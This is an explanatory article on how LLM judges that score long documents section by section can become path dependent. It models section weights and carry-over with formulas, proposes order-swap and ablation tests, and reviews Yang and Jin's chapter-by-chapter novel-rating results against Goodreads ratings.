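# Path dependence in language models that evaluate long documents section by section

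## Scoring a long text in sections

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that takes text as input and generates text in reply. Companies and researchers now use LLMs to grade other texts, including research reports, translations, novels and the answers of other language models, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive. An LLM used this way is called an LLM judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the judge as a function that takes an instruction and one or more texts and returns a judgement, sometimes with a written explanation. The instruction states the task and may include a rubric (a list of criteria) or a reference answer. The judgement can be a score for a single text, a preference between two or a ranking of several.

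Most tests of LLM judges have used short texts. In the seven earlier benchmarks that Chen and colleagues list, the average text length ranges from 94 to 446 tokens (a token is roughly three quarters of an English word). Their own benchmark averages about 9,250 tokens per text and compares the judges with human experts. With a plain prompt, GPT-5.2 agreed with the experts on 46% of judgements, averaged over the datasets, and GLM-5.1 on 61%. Judging a long document also requires checks that a short answer does not need, such as whether section eight contradicts section two.

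A judge can read a long document in sections and revise a running judgement after each one. A good or bad early impression may then bias later judgements. A judgement is path dependent when it depends on the order of the sections, or on the judge's earlier judgements, more than the content justifies.

### Why evaluators divide a text that fits

A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while it generates a reply, including the reply itself. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Context windows*, likens it to a "working memory". Most of Anthropic's current models, including Claude Fable 5.2, have a window of 1 million tokens. Nearly any report or novel now fits, since *War and Peace* is about 753,000 tokens long, as estimated in *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026). Until recently, windows were much smaller. For *What Matters in Evaluating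 Book-Length Stories?*, Yang and Jin (2025) collected 600 new novels averaging 121,000 tokens and had models rate 150 of them. Most models then had a limit of 128,000 tokens, which book-length stories often exceeded.

Evaluators still have a reason to divide a long text, because judges seem to look less closely at it whole than in pieces. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) asked models to flag errors in the same translations presented as short segments (103 tokens on average), whole documents (507) and bundles of five documents (2,713). The models flagged fewer errors in total as the input got longer. Claude's list of errors for a whole document ran to around 300 tokens, while its lists for the document's separate segments added up to about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu suspect that the models were keeping to the usual length of a chatbot reply, which is under 516 tokens in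 99% of cases and too short for a full list of a document's errors. The models they tested are now old, and a current one might handle 2,713 tokens easily, but a book is much harder.

In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), models searched for 36 known errors from *SPOT*, a benchmark of errors in scientific papers, first in the complete paper and then in only the page that contained the error. With the single page, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 4.7 percentage points of precision (the share of flagged errors that were real) and 13.5 points of recall (the share of real errors it flagged). Qwen2.5-VL-72B hardly changed. The comparison somewhat favors dividing the text, because someone had already picked out the right page.

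Models also do worse on longer inputs in more general tests, though none of these involved rating a text. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored 26 models on tasks such as retrieval and question answering, once over inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and once over inputs of up to 1 million. The average model's score was 24.3% lower over the wider range, while the score of Claude Opus 4.6, which fell least, was 8.5% lower. *LEAPS* (2026) tested 30 models, including GPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that performance at tracking a changing state fell significantly as inputs grew towards 512,000 tokens. Trouble finding the relevant passage explains only part of the decline. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) padded questions with irrelevant text and found that five models answered worse even when they could recite all the evidence word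 for word.

Dividing a text can also save money. Belcak and colleagues found that, on three openly available models, generating a token with a window of 256,000 tokens costs 3.6 to 7 times as much as with one of 16,000. Some of the procedures below may not save money, however, because they feed the same passages to the judge many times.

### Four procedures

The procedures differ mainly in their carried state, meaning whatever passes from one step to the next, such as earlier text, a summary, critiques or scores.

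In **one-pass scoring**, the judge receives the instruction and the whole text together and returns one judgement, perhaps with a separate score for each criterion. There is no carried state because there is only one step. The judge has every section in full when it scores the text, and it has no earlier verdict of its own that could influence the score.

In independent section scoring, the judge receives the instruction, one section and often some background at each step, and returns a score for that section. It never receives its earlier scores. A fixed rule, usually an average, combines the scores at the end.

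The background given to the judge varies. Yang and Jin, who call this "aggregation-based" evaluation, supply the book's title, genre and premise, a plot summary of the earlier chapters, and the current chapter. *Modeling Story Expectations* (2024) includes the full text of all preceding chapters in the prompt and has the model rate the latest one. In *Nomad* (2026), which describes a system that produces research reports, the judge receives the entire report, including later sections, followed by a second copy of the "marked section" it has to grade. Domhan and Zhu also provide the full document each time, but have the judge grade a single sentence. Their method kept the number of flagged errors far steadier as texts grew. They acknowledge that a judge grading one existing sentence at a time cannot penalise a sentence the translator left out. Section scores would miss an omitted chapter for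 the same reason.

In **incremental evaluation**, the judge reads each section together with material from the earlier steps, including the evaluation so far, and revises that evaluation. The evaluation after the last section is the final result, so no separate rule is needed to combine evaluations. In Yang and Jin's version, the judge writes a critique and a score from 0 to 100 for each of eight criteria, such as plot and characters, and then an overall score. From one chapter to the next, they prompt the judge to "update the evaluation", whereas in the other procedures it is prompted to evaluate the story.

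*CoheSentia* (Maimon and Tsarfaty, 2023) had human raters judge the coherence of machine-written stories in two ways. Some read the whole story and gave it a score from 0 to 100. Others saw one sentence at a time, decided whether it was coherent in itself and with the sentences before it, and scored the story only after the last sentence. The second group made many small decisions but never revised a running score, so their task only loosely resembles that of an incremental LLM judge.

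In **summary-based evaluation**, the model condenses the text first and judges it afterwards. In Yang and Jin's version, the model reads each chapter along with the summary so far and writes an updated summary. It judges the book only once, from the finished summary. The summary passed between steps is meant to describe the book without judging it. Yang and Jin cap the plot summary at 1,000 words and add character profiles and a few excerpts to show the writing style. This compresses a novel of 121,000 tokens severely, and the judge cannot mark down a fault that the summary leaves out. Another way to condense a book is to summarise its pieces separately and then merge the summaries, which *BooookScore* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2023) compares with updating one summary incrementally.

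For most of the models Yang and Jin tried, the incremental procedure agreed less with real readers' ratings than the other two procedures that break up the book.

### Two forms of incremental evaluation

"Revising a running judgement" can describe two rather different arrangements, and they leave the judge with different evidence.

In the full-transcript form, the whole evaluation is one long conversation. The evaluator sends section one, the judge replies with a critique and a score, and the evaluator then sends section two in the same conversation, and so on. Chat models work this way by default, with each message and reply staying in the context as input for later turns. When the judge scores section ten, its context also contains the full text of the first nine sections and its critiques and scores for them. The same thing happens when companies run many unrelated items through one conversation,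 often just to save tokens. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, is concerned about this practice and recommends a fresh context (a new model call with no earlier judgements in it) for each item.

In the rewritten-state form, the model evaluates each section in a new call that contains only that section, a summary of the earlier ones and the previous evaluation. Yang and Jin's incremental procedure works this way. At section ten, the only earlier evaluation available to the model is the ninth, which incorporates the previous eight. The model cannot reread section one to check whether early praise was deserved.

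Belcak and colleagues compared close relatives of these two forms on programming tasks. In one arrangement, the model kept its complete history; in the other, it rewrote a short description of the current state after each action and started afresh from that description. Claude Opus 4.5 did as well or better with the short description, while GPT 5.6 Sol lost 2.0 and 3.3 percentage points on the two sets of tasks. So a compact state can hold most of what a model needs to finish a job. I'd be slow to extend that to grading, because a model that repairs software can run the program again and discover that its notes are wrong, while a judge has no such test. Belcak and colleagues also point out that every rewrite loses information, and that rewriting an earlier summary loses more.

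The first form can turn into something like the second partway through. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that a developer can have the model replace the older turns of a conversation with a summary, either on request or once the input passes a set length. The most recent turns can stay word for word. The judge then has the later sections in full, but only what the summary kept of the earlier sections and its verdicts on them.

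### A strong opening and four weak sections

Suppose a consultant writes a report on a firm's five factories, with one section for each factory. The sections don't refer to each other, and a reader could take them in any order. The first section is excellent and gives a source for every cost estimate. The other four give cost estimates with no sources at all. A careful grader who saw each section alone would give the first 9 out of 10 and each of the others 5. (These scores, and the ones that follow, are hypothetical.)

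Scoring each section independently and taking a plain average gives (9 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 5.8. If the consultant moves the excellent section to the end, the result is still 5.8, provided that the background supplied with each section doesn't affect the judge's scores.

A model that scores a long text in one pass gives a single score, so no earlier verdict can influence that score. The order of the passages may still affect it, because a passage's position in a long input may change how much the passage counts.

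With incremental evaluation, the judge starts at 9. It reads the second section, notes the missing sources and lowers the running score to 8. The third section has the same fault, but the judge is updating an evaluation that already describes a well-documented report with one lapse, so it lowers the score only to 7.5. After the fifth section, the score is 7. If the order is reversed, the judge stays at 5 through the four weak sections, then raises the score to 6 after the excellent one at the end. The same five sections receive a 7 in one order and a 6 in the other. Since their order carries no meaning, their content cannot explain this difference, which is called path dependence.

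The order effect could also favor later sections. A judge that mostly scored whatever it had just read would finish near 5 in the original order and near 9 in the reverse. A judge that kept an exact running average would finish at 5.8 both times, so the problem depends on how much weight each update gives to old and new material, not on updating alone.

Summary-based evaluation depends on what the summary keeps. If the summary lists the costs for all five factories but omits that four of the sets have no sources, the judge may well give the report an 8. The order of the sections can also affect the score. Suppose the first version of the summary says the author documents every estimate, and no later update corrects this. The opening has then influenced the final score, even though no score was passed from one step to the next.

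### Legitimate memory and carry-over

A judge often needs the earlier text. A reader who opens a detective novel at the last chapter cannot tell whether the solution is fair. Mathematical papers rely on notation and results from earlier pages, so the single-page comparison in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* left out errors in equations and proofs. Memory can also lower a score, as when section eight contradicts section two. Memory is legitimate in all these cases because the earlier text changes what the later text means or whether it succeeds, and a judge would be wrong to ignore it.

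Carry-over is the effect of an earlier judgement on the score of a later section. The third factory's estimates lack sources whether or not the first factory's had them. If a judge takes off four points for that fault when it reads the section alone, but only two when it has just praised the opening, the two-point difference is carry-over. Yang and Jin noticed a similar pattern in their incremental judge, whose early opinions of a novel, good or bad, tended to persist even after later chapters that should have changed them.

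An experimenter can rarely separate the effect of an earlier verdict from the effect of the earlier text by looking at scores alone, because both make a later score depend on what came earlier. The experimenter can separate them by keeping the earlier text fixed and changing only the verdict attached to it. For example, the judge could be shown the same opening section, once with a 9 beside it and once with a 4, and asked each time to score section three. Any change in that score must come from the verdict. Removing the verdicts and keeping the text, as the prompt in *Modeling Story Expectations* does, stops earlier verdicts from affecting later scores, but a judge may still be more lenient after a good opening.

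A careful opening can arguably count in favor of later sections, because it is evidence about the author. If the judge can't check a cost estimate in section three, accurate estimates in section one are some reason to trust it. But the judge can see on the page whether the estimate comes with a source, so the quality of the opening is irrelevant to that question.

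## How a running score weights early and late sections

In the five-factory example, an incremental judge gave the same report a 7 in one order and a 6 in the other. Two different errors could cause this gap. The judge may adjust the running score by the wrong amounts, so that some sections count more than others. Or its opinion so far may change the score it gives the next section. Writing each error as a short formula helps show which experiments can distinguish them.

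### The weight of each section

Let $s_k$ be the score the judge gives to section $k$, and $S_k$ the running score after that section. The running score starts as the first section's score, so $S_1 = s_1$. After that, the judge moves it part of the way towards each new section score:

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k (s_k - S_{k-1})$$

The step size $w_k$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the new section has no effect on the running score, and at 1 the new section's score replaces it. If the running score is 8, the new section scores 4, and the step size is 0.25, the running score falls to 7.

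The formula also gives the weight of each section in the final score. Rearranged, it reads $S_k = (1-w_k)S_{k-1} + w_k s_k$, so every update multiplies the influence of all earlier sections by $1-w_k$. Section $j$ enters with weight $w_j$ and shrinks at each later update. In a text of $n$ sections, it ends with weight

$$w_j (1-w_{j+1})(1-w_{j+2})\cdots(1-w_n)$$

Unlike later sections, the first section enters with a weight of 1, because the judge has no earlier score to blend it with. Its final weight is $(1-w_2)(1-w_3)\cdots(1-w_n)$. The final weights of all the sections add up to 1.

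The sections count equally if the judge moves the running score a fraction $w_k = 1/k$ of the way towards the score of section $k$. After $n$ sections, the weight of section $j$ is then $\frac{1}{j} \times \frac{j}{j+1} \times \cdots \times \frac{n-1}{n} = \frac{1}{n}$. For example, the running score moves halfway towards the score of section two, but only a tenth of the way towards the score of section ten. To apply this rule, the judge needs the number of sections the running score already covers. It can count them if the whole conversation is in its context. If it receives only a summary and the latest evaluation, its input must also include the number.

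Suppose instead that the judge always moves by the same fraction $w$. The first of $n$ sections then keeps weight $(1-w)^{n-1}$, and the last has weight $w$. For ten sections, the weights are as follows:

| Step size | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 5 | Section 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/k$ | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 throughout | 0.387 | 0.043 | 0.059 | 0.100 |
| 0.3 throughout | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.050 | 0.300 |

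In a ten-section document, the first section counts nearly four times as much as the last with steps of 0.1. With steps of 0.3, the last counts more than seven times as much as the first. Path dependence can therefore favour either end. Extra weight on the earliest material is called primacy, and extra weight on the latest is called recency. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) notes that Hogarth and Einhorn found both in people in their work on belief adjustment. A judge can also favour both ends at once. With steps of just under 0.18, the first and last sections have the same weight, and each counts more than four times as much as the second.

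Whether the first or last section counts more also depends on the length of the text. With steps of 0.3, the first section outweighs the last in a text of four sections (0.343 against 0.3) but not in a text of five (0.240 against 0.3). A judge could therefore show primacy on short reports and recency on books while updating the same way on both, so results from short tests may not extend to long documents.

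In the factory report, the sections deserve scores of 9, 5, 5, 5 and 5, for a fair average of 5.8. If the running score moves 0.15 of the way toward each new section's score, it ends at 7.1 when the excellent section comes first and 5.6 when it comes last. If it moves 0.5 of the way, it ends at 5.3 when the excellent section comes first and 7.0 when it comes last.

### When the running score colours the next score

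So far the section scores themselves have been correct, but carry-over can distort them. Let $q_k$ be the score that section $k$ would get alone. The judge's actual score for the section is then

$$s_k = q_k + b(S_{k-1} - q_k)$$

where $b$ is the strength of the pull towards the running score. If the section deserves a 4, the running score is 8 and $b$ is 0.4, the judge gives it 4 + 0.4 × (8 − 4) = 5.6. With $b$ at 0 there is no carry-over. A negative $b$ would mean that a good opening makes the judge harsher on what follows.

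Averaging the section scores afterwards does not remove this error, because the scores are already wrong. In the factory report with $b$ = 0.4, the judge gives the five sections about 9, 6.6, 6.1, 5.9 and 5.8 if the excellent one comes first, for a plain average of 6.7. If the excellent section comes last, the average is 5.5. For ten sections, the same pull raises the first section's effective weight in a plain average from 0.10 to 0.28 and lowers the last section's to 0.06.

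The two errors are also hard to tell apart from the running score alone. Putting the second formula into the first gives

$$S_k = S_{k-1} + w_k(1-b)(q_k - S_{k-1})$$

so a pull towards the running score looks just like a smaller step. A judge with steps of 0.1 and no pull produces the same running scores as one with steps of 0.2 and a pull of 0.5. The experimenter needs the judge's separate score for each section, and also a score for the same section from a fresh context, to see which it is.

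Both formulas are simplified models of a judge. A language model doesn't carry out this arithmetic when it rewrites a critique, and its step size probably depends on what it has just read. For example, one fabricated source could reasonably justify a low score for the whole report. The pull might also be stronger after a bad opening than after a good one. Rounding can also keep the score from moving. With a step size of 0.1, a judge at 8 should move to 7.6 after a section worth 4. If it rounds to whole numbers and carries only those forward, it stays at 8 however many such sections it reads.

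Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) fitted weights like these to people and language models in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. Each player pressed four buttons that showed red or green. One button showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%, and after 2 to 15 presses the player had to name the odd one out. A fitted number, β, describes how a player weights the earlier results. If β is zero, all the results count equally. If it is positive, a result's weight shrinks geometrically as it gets older, as it does with a constant step (a step of 0.3 corresponds to a β of about 0.36). If it is negative, the earliest results count most.

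The best players had a β near zero, while many weak models had values well above or below it. Longer reasoning usually moved a model's β towards zero. In one game, the evidence switched from button C to button A around the eleventh press. The fitted memory of gpt-oss-20b still favoured C with low reasoning effort, but shifted to A with high effort. The task has a correct answer and involves no grading, but it shows that models can err in both directions and that reasoning can reduce the error.

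### Four tests

An experimenter can look for path dependence by changing one thing at a time.

The simplest test is to swap the order of the sections and compare the final scores. This measures the total effect of order but doesn't show whether it comes from uneven score adjustments, the running score's influence on later judgments, or a tendency to notice text more in some positions.

A second test is to **replace the opening and keep the rest**. The judge reads the factory report once with its excellent first section and once with a poor one, and the experimenter compares the scores for sections two to five. The final score is not a useful comparison, because it should change when part of the report changes. If the running score after the opening is 9 in one version and 4 in the other, a pull of 0.4 makes the second factory's score differ by 2 points. Uneven steps would not change that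 section score. The test therefore isolates the opening's influence on later scores, but that influence could come from the opening's text or from the judge's verdict on it.

An experimenter can isolate the effect of an earlier score by replacing it with a false one and leaving the text unchanged, as *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did with randomised scores. If later scores shift, that is convincing evidence that the earlier score influences them. If they don't, the evidence against an influence is weaker when the earlier section is still in the context, because the judge may disregard a false score that doesn't fit the section but still rely on one it gave itself.

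The last test is to delete the earlier judgements but keep the facts. In Yang and Jin's incremental procedure, the experimenter would remove the previous evaluation from each call and leave the summary. The resulting change in the later section's score is the combined effect of the old scores and critiques. Any influence the opening still has must come from its content.

A summary can contain verdicts of its own, so deleting every judgement also means changing phrases like "the first section is well documented" to "the first section gives a source for every estimate". The deletions also shorten the prompt, which may itself affect the answer. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026) addresses a similar problem by comparing an organised list of facts with a plain restatement of the same facts and with a control text of equal length, to separate the effect of organising the facts from the effect of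 adding text.

If swapping the sections changes the final score but replacing the opening does not change the later section scores, the running score probably weights the sections unevenly, and a plain average of the section scores should fix the problem. If replacing the opening changes the later scores only while the earlier judgements are in the context, the evaluator should remove those judgements. If the later scores change even without the judgements, a fresh context that still includes the earlier text will not be enough.

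### What happens when researchers reorder the evidence

Several recent studies have run versions of the swap on language models that estimate a probability or quantity from a series of facts. None of them involved grading a document, but the same logic applies, since the same facts should produce the same final estimate.

Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models points from an unknown curve and asked for its height at 41 positions. (Engineers use models this way as "surrogates" for expensive experiments.) Lei and Cooper revealed the same 20 points one at a time in three orders: most informative first, least informative first, and random. They tested each order on 60 curves, ten from each of six families, and the models answered with a number without first writing out any reasoning.

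As a control, Lei and Cooper gave the same sequences to a Gaussian process, a standard statistical method for fitting curves. With fixed settings, its final fit depends only on which points it has received, so it ended in the same state in every order, while the language models could end with different results. The Gaussian process's uncertainty shrank steadily. The language models' confidence, measured from the probabilities of the tokens in their answers, fell at first and then recovered, and it reached its lowest level later when the least informative points came first.

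Each prompt contained the points revealed so far but none of the model's earlier predictions, so the order of the evidence must have been enough to change the model's answers. If judges of long documents behave the same way, removing old scores from the context will not make them independent of order. But predicting a curve without reasoning is very different from reading a report, and the effect could be weaker in a judge that reasons before it scores.

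Lei and Cooper also inserted a contradictory point in the middle or near the end of the sequence. Accuracy recovered least after the late point, when few good points remained to correct it. They calculated a separate false value for each position, so the comparison does not test order alone.

In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) had language models read summaries of ten experiments and estimate the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. One summary strongly supported the hypothesis and the other nine were neutral. The researchers placed the strong summary first, fourth, seventh or tenth, and kept the neutral ones in the same order.

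Qwen3-30B, answering without reasoning, gave a higher probability when the strong summary came first. For probabilities near 50%, the difference was about 4 percentage points. Letting the model reason cut it to about 1 point. GPT-5.6-sol showed no clear difference, and Claude Opus 5 gave a probability about 1.5 points higher with the opposite order. These small effects suggest that strong current models weight a short list of facts almost evenly when they read it all at once, but they don't show what happens over ten updates of a running score.

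A swap test can miss position bias. One model that Igoe and colleagues trained themselves responded as strongly to the key summary in last place as in first, so comparing only those two positions would have made it look unbiased. Reversing a document can miss the same bias, so an experimenter should also try the strong section in the middle.

*Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (Feng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger effects. Nine models received a patient's findings one by one and could diagnose at any point. Reordering the early findings changed 29.0% to 52.9% of the final outcomes, depending on the model. But a model that stops early in both orders has seen different findings in each, so this figure mixes the effect of order with the effect of missing evidence. When a model continued in both orders until the evidence was sufficient, its probabilities for the ten candidate diagnoses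 were nearly the same at that point, but its final diagnoses still often differed. An incremental judge normally reads to the end, so the 29.0% to 52.9% range probably overstates the risk for document grading.

Similar caution applies to the conclusion that models show primacy in *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The study presented evidence from historical London trials in three rounds, with the evidence for conviction either first or last. After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87.0% of cases in one order and 21.9% in the other, even with instructions to update by the rules of probability. But by then it had read different evidence in the two orders, so only the verdicts after the third round can test for an effect of order.

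### Ruling out noise and changes of meaning

A judge can give the same text different scores on two readings, so a difference between two section orders may be only noise. Running each order several times shows whether scores differ more between orders than within one. Suppose repeated scores of a document have a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The difference between two single readings then has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a one-point gap on one document is weak evidence of an order effect. Averaging the difference over 20 documents reduces its standard deviation to about 0.16. Twenty readings of one document can't show whether the effect holds for others.

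Random differences in score tend to cancel out when the experimenter averages them with their signs, but every random change adds to a count of changed verdicts. The proportion of diagnoses that changed in Feng and colleagues' study therefore needs to be compared with the proportion that change when a model sees the same order twice. In the same study, inserting repeated findings instead of irrelevant text changed the next response in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons, even though neither insertion added any medical information.

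Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, used a stricter check, in which the judge compares two identical texts and should call a tie. For a long document, the equivalent is to swap two identical sections, which should not change the score. Usami and colleagues also found that passing this check is not enough. With a strict prompt, Qwen2.5-32B never preferred one of two identical answers in 102 trials, but it picked the better of two unequal answers only 58.8% of the time. A judge that gives every report a 7 would pass all four tests above, so the experimenter should also confirm that the judge lowers its score when a section gets worse.

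A test that swaps early and late sections should keep the rest of the prompt in place. In *Same Evidence, Different Judgments* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues asked models about an image and a text that contradicted it. In a layout from earlier research, where the instructions moved with the text, one model followed the image 28.6 percentage points less often when the image came last. With the instructions fixed at the start, the same model followed the image 9.5 points more often when it came last. The rubric should stay fixed too, because *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that a criterion's position in the prompt significantly affected its score in 58 of 60 tests.

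The harder problem is that moving a section can change its meaning. If section three uses a term that section two defines, swapping them can legitimately lower the score. The sections in a swap test should make sense in any order, like those on the five factories, and the experimenter should first remove phrases such as "as shown above". Human readers can then check that the two versions are equally good. A replacement opening should likewise be worse in some way that doesn't matter later, while keeping every definition and fact that the later sections rely on.

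Few long documents can have their sections reordered without changing their meaning or quality. An argument builds on its premises, and a novel with its chapters reversed is a different and probably worse novel. Averaging the scores over several orders, one possible remedy for path dependence, has the same problem. For such texts, the better tests are to change the earlier score or delete the earlier judgements, since both keep the text in its original order.

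## Language models that rated novels chapter by chapter

Yang and Jin ran the incremental procedure on whole novels and compared it with the alternatives on the same books. Its ratings agreed least with those of readers. Whether early impressions caused this is much less clear, because they changed several things at once.

### The novels and the readers' ratings

The LongStoryEval dataset contains 600 novels published between the start of 2024 and January 2025, the longest of which has 397,000 tokens. Yang and Jin took each book's average rating and a total of 340,000 reviews from Goodreads, a website where readers give books one to five stars. The training data of all the models they compared ended in 2023, so no model could have seen the books or the reviews. The average ratings in the 150-book test set range from 2.90 stars for Melissa Marr's *Remedial Magic* to 4.62 for Kristin Hannah's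 *The Women*.

An average rating measures how much the people who chose to read a book liked it, which is related to quality but not the same thing. Goodreads users also read novels from beginning to end, so their early impressions may affect their ratings. If they do, a model influenced by early impressions in the same way would match those ratings no less closely, and might match them better.

To compare a judge's scores with the ratings, Yang and Jin used Kendall's correlation, which looks at every possible pair of books. If the judge and the readers put $C$ pairs in the same order and $D$ pairs in opposite orders, then in its simplest form

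$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

where $n$ is the number of books. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random scores. The test set has 11,175 pairs. The correlations below are multiplied by 100, so a judge with a score of 10 puts about 55% of pairs in the readers' order, if there are no ties.

### What the incremental judge carried forward

With each new chapter, the judge received the previous evaluation, which contained critiques and scores. An early opinion could therefore be carried forward to chapter 30 in the scores, the critiques or both, and the study cannot separate their effects.

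The published prompt doesn't include the number of chapters already evaluated or the weight to give a new one, so the model has to estimate how far to move the score. If all 40 chapters of a novel counted equally, the last chapter would move the running score only a fortieth of the way towards its own score. A last chapter that rates 20 points below the running score should therefore lower it by half a point.

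### The incremental judge came last

These are the correlations between each model's overall scores and the readers' ratings:

| Model | Independent section scoring | Summary-based | Incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.2 | 13.4 | 10.9 |
| DeepSeek-v2.5 | 15.1 | 14.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.3 | 9.7 | 9.3 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 13.8 | 13.0 | 9.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 11.6 | 12.4 | 6.7 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 9.0 | 8.3 | 4.2 |

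The incremental procedure had the lowest figure for all six models. It also cost the most and took the longest. Five evaluations of the test set with GPT-4o cost $499 and took 71 hours, compared with $416 and 51 hours for independent scoring and $94 and 13 hours for the summary-based procedure.

All of these correlations are low. GPT-4o put about 57.6% of pairs in the readers' order with independent scoring and about 55.5% with incremental evaluation, a difference of roughly 240 of the 11,175 pairs.

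One-pass scoring did even worse. On the books that fit into 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o reached 5.5 and DeepSeek-v2.5 reached 4.8, and their critiques were often too generic to capture the particular story. One-pass scoring involves no earlier verdict that could influence the result, so its poor performance must have another cause. The comparison with the other procedures is loose, however, because the subset leaves out the longest books.

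Are the gaps between the procedures larger than chance would produce? For unrelated rankings of 150 books, the standard error of Kendall's correlation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2(2n+5)}{9n(n-1)}} \approx 0.055$$

or 5.5 points on the scale of the table. Mixtral's incremental score of 4.2 is therefore hard to distinguish from random guessing. The gaps between independent and incremental scoring, at 3.0 to 4.9 points, are also smaller than one standard error. This is not quite the right comparison, because the procedures rated the same books and some of the chance variation cancels out. The right one would be a margin of error for the difference itself, which Yang and Jin don't report.

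Their other experiments give a rough idea of how seriously to take a gap of this size. When they removed the definitions of the criteria from the summary-based prompt, DeepSeek-v2.5's correlation fell from 14.4 to 10.4. When they replaced GPT-4o's summaries with GPT-4o-mini's, GPT-4o's correlation as a judge fell from 13.4 to 10.1. They describe neither change as significant, yet both are about as large as the gaps that lead them to recommend against incremental evaluation. The stronger evidence is that the gap is in the same direction for all six models, though this is weaker than six separate confirmations because all the models were tested on the same 150 books and the same readers' ratings.

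### Knowing what readers like mattered more

Yang and Jin also trained a judge of their own, NovelCritique, which reached 27.7, or about 64% of pairs in the readers' order. They started from Llama 3.1-8B and trained it on 176,000 reviews of the 450 books outside the test set. People with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review, so they removed reviews until each book's mix of stars matched its full set of ratings. They also adjusted for strict and generous reviewers. If a reviewer's ratings have mean $\mu_u$ and standard deviation $\sigma_u$, a rating $S$ becomes

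$$S' = \frac{S - \mu_u}{\sigma_u} \times \sigma_{\text{plat}} + \mu_{\text{plat}}$$

where $\mu_{\text{plat}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{plat}}$ are the mean and standard deviation for the whole site. Three stars from someone who usually gives two thus count for more than three stars from someone who usually gives five.

NovelCritique uses the summary-based procedure, in which untrained Llama 3.1-8B scored 12.4, so training on reviews added about 15 points. That is several times the gap between any two of the procedures in the table. NovelCritique is not given the full chapters, so the summaries and excerpts must have been enough to rank the novels far better than GPT-4o did. The general models probably had not learned what Goodreads readers like. Some of the gain may come from simple patterns, though. The input includes each book's genres, and a model could learn from 450 books that readers rate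 some genres higher than others.

The survey *Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026) suggests, based on this result, that training data from the relevant field may help more than a larger model. But it also cites Deering and Penn (2025), who found no such advantage for a model fine-tuned on human story ratings. The survey reports that language models agree well with people when they rank story-writing systems, but only weakly to moderately on individual stories. Yang and Jin's task is the harder of these two kinds, since it requires a score for each book.

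More recent results on individual stories aren't much better. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and model ratings of human-written stories on 11 subjective qualities. The highest Kendall correlation was 0.31, for elaboration, which partly reflects length and detail, and the correlation for surprise was 0.01.

Yang and Jin did not train an incremental version of NovelCritique, so their results don't show whether incremental evaluation is worse. The results suggest that a judge can have much bigger problems than path dependence.

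### Other explanations for the gap

Yang and Jin give two reasons for the weak incremental results, and neither is that the model formed a strong first impression. One is that the task is harder, because the model has to understand the new chapter and also decide how it should change the existing evaluation. They say this is especially hard for the weaker models, and their figures fit that fairly well. Compared with independent scoring, the correlation fell by 42% for Llama 3.1-8B and 53% for Mixtral, and by 23% to 28% for the other four models.

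The other reason is that inconsistency accumulates over many updates. This can do a lot of damage even if the judge has no bias towards the opening. Suppose a novel has 40 chapters and the judge makes a random error, with a standard deviation of 2 points, every time it writes down a score. Independent scoring averages 40 separate errors, which leaves an error of about 0.3 points in the final score. An incremental judge passes each error on to the next step. If it otherwise weights the chapters evenly, an error made at chapter $j$ keeps $j/40$ of its size at the end. Together the errors have a standard deviation of

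$$2\sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{40}\left(\frac{j}{40}\right)^2} \approx 7.4$$

points. These numbers are hypothetical, and a real judge's errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Still, they show that random errors alone could produce a lower correlation. The late errors also count most here, because they have had the least time to fade, which is the reverse of a lasting first impression.

This is still path dependence in a broad sense, because a chance error in an earlier judgement affects the final one. Repeating the whole procedure and averaging the results reduces this random error, but not a consistent pull towards the opening. Yang and Jin averaged five runs for the closed models, including GPT-4o, and the gap remained. In the example, however, averaging five independent runs only reduces the error from 7.4 points to 3.3, so the gap could still be due to random error.

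Another difference is that independent scoring reports an average over all the chapters, while incremental evaluation reports only the model's last output. An average can take many more values than a single score, so it may separate books that would otherwise tie. Unlike the other two, the summary-based procedure gives its judge excerpts and a summary instead of the chapters. Any of these differences could lower the correlation for incremental evaluation.

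Judging a text in pieces is probably not the cause, because independent scoring does that too. It may even help people, since the human raters in *CoheSentia* agreed with each other more when they judged a paragraph sentence by sentence than when they gave it one score.

### The evidence for early impressions

The most direct evidence comes from Yang and Jin, who remark in an appendix that the judge's early opinions, good or bad, tended to persist. They give no figures or examples to support this.

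Carry-over would produce this pattern, but so could a fair judge. If the first 30 chapters deserve 85 and the next one deserves 45, the average falls only to 83.7. A reader who saw harsh criticism of the new chapter and an almost unchanged score might reasonably think the judge was stuck. If the last ten of 40 chapters all deserved 45, however, the score should fall to 75, and an almost unchanged score would suggest carry-over. Without the scores, we can't tell which of these cases Yang and Jin saw.

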